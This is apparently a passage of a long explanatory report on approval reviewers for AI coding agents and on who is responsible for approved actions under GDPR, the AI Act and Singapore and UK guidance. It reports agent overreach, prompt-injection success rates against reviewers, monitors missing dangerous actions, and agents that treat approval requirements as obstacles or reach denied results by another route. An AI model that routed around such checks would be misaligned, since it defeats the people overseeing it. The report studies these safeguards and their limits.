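By late 2026, Anthropic's documentation required a user overriding a block to name both the action and the detail that made it dangerous. "You can force-push" was not enough unless the user also named the branch, the separate line of work that Claude would overwrite. The permission normally covered only one action.

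Users can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The reviewer then blocks any attempt to upload changes to the shared project, even if it would otherwise allow this. But the software doesn't save the instruction as a rule. The reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when a long conversation is compacted, as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a "deny" rule.

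### From an option to the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced that most of its other apps would follow. By late November, auto mode was the default for ordinary Claude Code sessions on every plan, except at organisations using a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

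Part of the case for the change was a comparison of real sessions from May and June. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the score for deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

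This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, where users had files to lose. It also suggests that auto mode's advantage extends beyond tests with planted commands. But users chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for different tasks. A developer might approve actions by hand when working on a live database and use auto mode for a small experiment. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the two methods were equally good at preventing it.

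The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 manual sessions with serious harm and 72 in auto mode, making auto mode slightly worse overall. Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed to rule this out. A model also did the grading, and it may have missed some of the same dangers as the model that reviewed the actions.

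Companies that use auto mode have kept people involved in some decisions, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, goes back to checking each tool call when working on live infrastructure. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use standing rules to forbid the most dangerous deletions. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people.

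These choices fit Anthropic's advice to keep human review for high-stakes changes. A careful person may know that a server is about to handle a busy day's orders, or that a colleague still uses a folder that looks abandoned. But someone who reviews changes only occasionally has to notice when Claude is about to make a high-stakes one, or write an "ask" rule that brings back the approval prompt.

Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer was useful. This is weak evidence, because at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless tool calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one needless block. Someone would have to check what the reviewer had stopped to know whether the blocks were useful.

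### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its internet access. Actions within those limits need no approval. If an action would go beyond them, a second agent decides whether to allow it, instead of the user. The setting appears in the ChatGPT desktop app as "Approve for me", according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

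Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions based on use within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. With manual approval, the other 720 would each interrupt the user. Auto-review approves 713 of them and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720.

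Most of the protection in this example comes from the sandbox, since nobody reviews 93% of the actions. OpenAI's guide *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it replaces the person who answers approval requests but doesn't change which actions need approval. If too many routine actions need approval, the guide recommends adjusting the sandbox rather than having the reviewer keep approving them.

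| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Most reading, and edits inside the project folder | Anything the sandbox and other settings allow |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls |
| After repeated denials | Goes back to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's current turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
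| False negatives in the developer's own test of overreach | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of invented cases |

The last row doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. Real overreach may be harder to recognise than invented examples because it often looks like a sensible part of the task. The companies also disagree about what a reviewer should read. OpenAI gives its reviewer more context and lets it look up missing facts, while Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and tool results made its reviewer worse at catching overreach.

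They agree that a separate model should make the decision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that training an agent to finish tasks gives it a reason to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, which also makes it easier to test. After a denial, OpenAI instructs Codex not to pursue the same result by another route, which is more information than a person's bare "deny" usually gives.

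Users can approve a single retry of an action that Auto-review recently denied, but the reviewer checks the retry too. It takes the user's approval into account but may still refuse if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial. A company can therefore configure the model to keep refusing an action the user has explicitly approved, whereas in an ordinary approval gate the person's decision is final.

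### A safeguard that usually works

On the day auto mode launched, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections against prompt injection are "non-deterministic by nature", meaning the same input may produce different results. Willison preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections with fixed rules.

In Yan's tests of tool labelling, a language model classified each of 20 tools ten times. It gave the ten clear tools the same labels every time, but gave five of the ten difficult ones different action labels on different runs. A model reviewer may be similarly consistent about obvious dangers and unreliable about the doubtful cases, where users most need it.

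A small error rate also adds up. If a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one of four such actions gets through. An agent that is merely overeager may take a long time to attempt four dangerous actions, but an attacker can make many attempts, which is why Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

The main reply is that people are unreliable too. Anthropic argued in March that an imperfect reviewer can still be much safer than letting the agent act unchecked. The study of 1,053 testers extended that argument to manual approval. Willison accepted this in August but still wanted independent evidence about prompt injection.

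Anthropic had by then paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run such a test. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.83% figure may already have been out of date.

The test is weaker evidence about the reviewers than those two figures suggest. With no reviewer, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. Auto-review had a much larger effect. Without it, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. It prevented about two-thirds of those successful attacks, but 42 of the 720 attempts still succeeded.

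OpenAI largely concedes Willison's point. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in their own tests where someone could mislead Auto-review, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. They say it gives up predictability so that it can judge situations that fixed rules can't describe. For its own internal use, OpenAI also requires Codex to run in a sandbox, and a network policy allows connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

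As with approval gates, fixed limits are more dependable for actions that software can identify. Willison's preference for them is therefore a good reason to use them for as many actions as possible and leave the reviewer only those that need judgement.

### Denials as labelled data

Model reviewers have brought annotation back into the approval process. The 52 cases of overreach that Anthropic used came from sessions in which an employee had denied an action or the action had been flagged afterwards. Employees pressed "deny" to stop Claude, and Anthropic later used those decisions as labels to test whether a model would have stopped it too.

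The Blocker in the 2017 Atari experiments also took over from the people whose decisions it had learned from. Auto mode's reviewer is instead a general language model following written instructions. Anthropic describes using the denials to test and adjust the model, not to train it from scratch, so a few dozen examples were enough to be useful.

Using employees' approvals as labels, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found that Auto-review would have approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that employees had approved in March 2026. This is a reasonable way to measure needless denials, because most requests are harmless and most approvals are therefore correct. But it can't measure how often Auto-review approves dangerous requests, because any that an employee carelessly approved would count as harmless, and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

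Denials are more informative about danger but need sorting, because people also refuse harmless commands they find unnecessary. The denials also exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. If people and the reviewer tend to miss the same things, as the testers and auto mode did, a test built from people's denials will make the reviewer look better than it is.

Developers fill some of the gaps with invented cases. Trębacz and colleagues used them because ordinary work at OpenAI contained too few dangerous situations. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for actions that auto mode wrongly allowed. Anthropic improved the reviewer using examples Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it on examples it had withheld. The improved reviewer caught about half of the cases the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

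The supply of real denials may shrink as model reviewers spread, because people in auto mode answer few prompts and so produce few labels. They can still correct the reviewer by approving an action it blocked, and OpenAI monitors how often its users do this, but these corrections reveal only false positives. When the reviewer allows a dangerous action, nobody sees a prompt, so the mistake enters the data only if someone later notices the damage or looks for it. To measure its reviewer's false negative rate, a company would have to pay people to check a random sample of the actions the reviewer allowed, just as it would for a review queue.

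## Who is responsible for an approved action

If an annotator mislabels an email, the company training the model is responsible for finding the mistake. The company chose the categories, wrote the instructions and decided how many people would label each item. Anyone harmed by the finished model will complain to the company, and would have trouble finding out who labelled what.

An approval prompt links an action to the person who approved it. If a manager approves an agent's request to send a confidential budget to the wrong address, the client's log can show the manager's name, the time and the word "allowed". The manager appears to have made the decision, although the log may not show what the manager knew. If a model reviews the action instead, there may be no click to record, and the action is traced to whoever chose the settings.

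Customers can usually hold a company responsible for its AI agent's actions, whether or not an employee approved them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they answer for an agent as they would for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. But the company's responsibility to customers doesn't determine how it treats the employee who pressed "allow", or how it shares the cost with the agent's developer.

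### When a click makes a decision human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them (*Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives credit scoring and online recruitment without human involvement as examples.

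The DPO Centre's *Article 22* reproduces the article's three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The meaning of "solely" therefore matters. If any click by an employee made a decision human, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "allow" on every decision, and the people affected would lose these safeguards. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, last revised in 2018, rule this out by requiring the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

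In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring by the German agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and sent the scores to lenders, who made the final decisions. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Having a person make the final decision therefore doesn't necessarily exempt the earlier steps from the law on automated decisions.

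Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on solely automated decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits these decisions by default, with safeguards, and keeps the general prohibition only for those that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*).

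The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the ICO's 2026 draft guidance requires human involvement to be active rather than tokenistic. A recruiter who accepts every rejection an agent proposes would probably not meet that standard.

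### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act deals with the design of the system as well as the decision. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, which include those intended for certain uses in areas such as employment, credit and policing. Unlike the expert group's 2019 definition of human-in-the-loop, it will be binding. According to the amended text, which the Commission publishes online as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

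- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but awareness of it is a weak requirement. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the duty would also be difficult to enforce. They object that it falls mainly on providers, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the *deployer*, the organisation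 using the system, decides how many cases each employee reviews.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two such people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border control. For other high-risk uses, Article 14 sets no number of reviewers and no minimum time per decision.

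Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the high-risk chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and those sections contain both articles. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

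| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including duties to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans added by the amending law |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
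| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. A company deploying a credit-scoring agent today therefore has to follow the GDPR and the AI Act's bans and transparency rules, but has no duty under Article 14 until December 2027.

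The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions cover them, but calls its views on agents preliminary. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, say that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement, because classification depends on the system's purpose. The guidelines also treat an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

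A decision can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a person meaningfully approves it, but under the AI Act the system remains high-risk and the company still has to arrange effective oversight.

### A credit limit changed in five steps

Article 22 refers to "a decision", and much of Article 14 concerns a system's "output". Those words suit a model that scores a loan application and shows the result to a bank employee. They are harder to apply to an agent that reaches a result in several steps. Suppose a bank in the EU uses an agent to review its customers' credit cards:

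1. The agent reads a customer's payment history and finds two late payments.
2. It searches the customer's messages, finds one about lost shifts at work and adds "unstable income" to the customer's record. The message was about the customer's brother.
3. It uses this note to raise the customer's risk rating from medium to high.
4. It proposes cutting the card's limit from 3,000 to 500 euros. A clerk sees the rating and the proposed limit, and presses "allow".
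5. It changes the limit and writes to the customer, who can't pay for a car repair the following week.

Step 4 looks most like the decision, because it leads directly to the lower limit and the clerk could have prevented that. If the clerk examined the account and had the authority to refuse, the decision was probably not solely automated, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply. If the clerk accepts every high rating, a lawyer could argue that the click was a token gesture and the decision was solely automated. The lawyer could also cite the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the rating in step 3 was the real decision. But SCHUFA sent its scores to other companies, whereas this bank produced its own rating, so a court might not extend the ruling to this case. The bank could also dispute whether a lower limit affects the customer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

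The mistake happened in step 2, which few people would call a decision. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected, but the customer has to know the note exists before asking for a correction.

The agent would be high-risk under the AI Act from December 2027 because it evaluates creditworthiness. Under the draft guidelines, all five steps would count as one system, so the bank could not treat the note as harmless preparation. It is less clear who would oversee step 2, because the clerk can override the proposed limit but never sees how the agent chose it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in chains of agents that pass work along without showing a person the intermediate results. It leaves open whether Article 14 allows oversight by later audits or general supervision, or whether the EU would have to amend the article.

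The bank could divide the work between two people. The clerk would approve each limit change, with the customer's message displayed beside the proposed limit. Reading "my brother lost his shifts" takes a few seconds, but the clerk would get far too many prompts if every note the agent writes also needed approval. A second employee would monitor all the accounts for patterns that a clerk who sees one customer at a time is unlikely to notice. If "unstable income" suddenly appeared on twice as many records, for example, the second employee could stop the agent.

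A chain of steps is harder to oversee when it crosses company boundaries. In an example from *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a person tells a chatbot about personal problems, hints about the person's health later surface in a different setting, and an insurer's software uses them to raise a premium. Each company may find nothing wrong with its own step. The draft guidelines would judge linked steps together, but that may not help here because the chatbot's provider never intended the chatbot for pricing insurance. No employee at any one company could have approved or refused the whole chain.

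An ordinary purchase would usually fall outside both rules. If the bank's agent ordered 500 office chairs instead of 50, it would not have made a decision about a person, and buying furniture is not a high-risk use. Contract law and the bank's own policies would determine who paid. The same broadly applies when a user approves the wrong flight suggested by a personal agent, although the airline must still follow consumer law.

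### Guidance written for agents

In January 2026, Singapore launched the most detailed government guidance on approvals. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that nobody can watch everything agents do at scale. It advises organisations to require human approval at selected checkpoints:

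| When to ask | Example |
|---|---|
| The stakes are high | The agent wants to edit sensitive data |
| The action is irreversible | The agent wants to send a payment |
| The behaviour is unusual | The agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median |
| The user has set a limit | A purchase costs more than the user chose to allow |

If the approver is unreachable, the system should deny the action by default. This keeps a person in the loop in the strict sense, because the agent cannot take the action unless someone approves it.

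The framework also divides responsibility within an organisation. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for and which data they can access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set protections, and users complete training and report problems. In one case study, the accounting firm PwC makes the owner of a report-drafting system accountable for proper oversight, while the people who use its drafts check them for accuracy. A mistake in a draft could therefore be partly the owner's responsibility, even if a reviewer approved the draft.

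IMDA recommends auditing approvals by measuring how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean people are approving everything without thinking but, as with Claude Code's approval rates, it may also mean there was little to reject. Response times are somewhat more informative, because someone who answers in one second can't have read a long command.

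For high-risk actions, the framework suggests asking people to write a justification before they approve or reject. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the extra typing made approval the easier choice. Asking for a reason for either decision should at least avoid that, though IMDA cites no test of this.

In another case study, the Chinese technology company Tencent describes how its coding agent CodeBuddy handles permissions. The agent can read files freely, but approval to edit them lasts only for the current session. Approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project, though CodeBuddy may still require new approval for a suspicious command that resembles an approved one. It also explains complex commands in plain language.

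British guidance is less specific about approvals. The CMA tells businesses to have "a human in the loop", but its examples describe someone with appropriate experience regularly reviewing an agent's refund decisions or conversations with customers. The agent doesn't wait for approval, so this is closer to human-on-the-loop. It suits refunds, because a company that wrongly refuses one can pay it later. For agents that make significant decisions about people, the ICO recommends informing those people, letting them contest the decision and allowing meaningful human intervention, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The ICO (2026) plans to publish dedicated guidance on agents in 2026/27.

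### Whether the approver takes the blame

The main objection to relying on an approver is that this person can become what Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish examined accidents involving highly automated systems, including the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had limited control, and so protect the reputation of the system and its makers.

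Ben Green reached a related conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things the evidence suggests they generally can't, such as reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. Requiring oversight could then make matters worse by reassuring the public about a faulty algorithm and letting agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could go ahead.

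*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Elish's argument to agents. It describes a reviewer who handled 300 proposals a day and approved freezes based on something the agent had inferred. The book calls this a design "for blame rather than for control". It argues that the approvals are evidence that the oversight failed, and that the problem should have been fixed in the agent's planning, where the inference was introduced. Under the GDPR, the organisation remains responsible whatever the reviewer decided.

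Whether an approver deserves blame depends largely on four things, and in the bank example other people control most of them:

| The approver needs | For the clerk, this means | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Being able to refuse a cut without being penalised for it | The bank |
| Information | Seeing the message behind "unstable income" | The agent's developer and the bank |
| Time | Having a few minutes to read the account | The bank |
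| Competence | Knowing when lost shifts make a loan risky | The clerk, with training from the bank |

A shortage of any one of these can make the approval nearly worthless. A reviewer who handles 300 proposals in eight hours without a break has 96 seconds for each, which is enough to read a short statement and compare it with a message. But if each case takes ten minutes to investigate, the same reviewer can properly handle only 48 a day. An employer that still expects 300 has effectively decided that most won't get a proper review.

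There is still a good case for naming an approver, because approval can be a form of consent, especially when people approve actions that affect their own money or files. Only the traveller can decide whether they want to spend 900 dollars on a flight. They also know the purpose of the trip, so they mainly need to see the right price, date and destination. This argument is much weaker for the clerk, because the bank's customer hasn't agreed to anything. The clerk approves the action on the bank's behalf, so the bank should answer for it.

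Naming an approver also creates a record that can help investigators, even if the approver was careless. An entry such as "approved by the clerk at 10:42" mostly helps them find someone to blame. To find the cause, they need to know what the prompt displayed, which messages the agent had read and which rules were in force. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends relying on records that the surrounding software makes at the time, because an agent's later explanation of its own behaviour is untrustworthy. It would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure the agent. But an approver shares responsibility if they see a plain warning about deleting a company's database, have the authority and time to refuse, and press "allow" anyway.

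People affected by a decision also need someone they can appeal to. In the bank example, human judgement is probably most useful at this stage. The customer can explain that the message was about a brother, which gives an employee a reason to look at one note in one account. The employee needs the authority to restore the limit but doesn't have to be the clerk who approved the cut, and someone else may find it easier to admit the mistake. However, an appeal comes too late to help the customer pay for last week's car repair, and it can't undo the harm from actions such as leaking medical records.

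Elish and Green are therefore right about many approvals in their current form, but their arguments don't show that approvals are useless. The evidence Green demands would help show which approvals work. For example, a bank could plant 100 proposals based on false notes. If its clerks refuse 90, the bank has some grounds for relying on them. If they catch only about one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, it can hardly blame an individual clerk for missing a bad proposal that wasn't planted.

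According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no court has yet decided how to divide responsibility between the organisation that deploys an agent and the person who reviewed its actions. IMDA advises organisations to set out their suppliers' obligations in a contract before deploying an agent. A bank could similarly write down which facts its clerks must check, how many cases they can be expected to handle, and which mistakes remain the bank's responsibility even after a clerk has pressed "allow".
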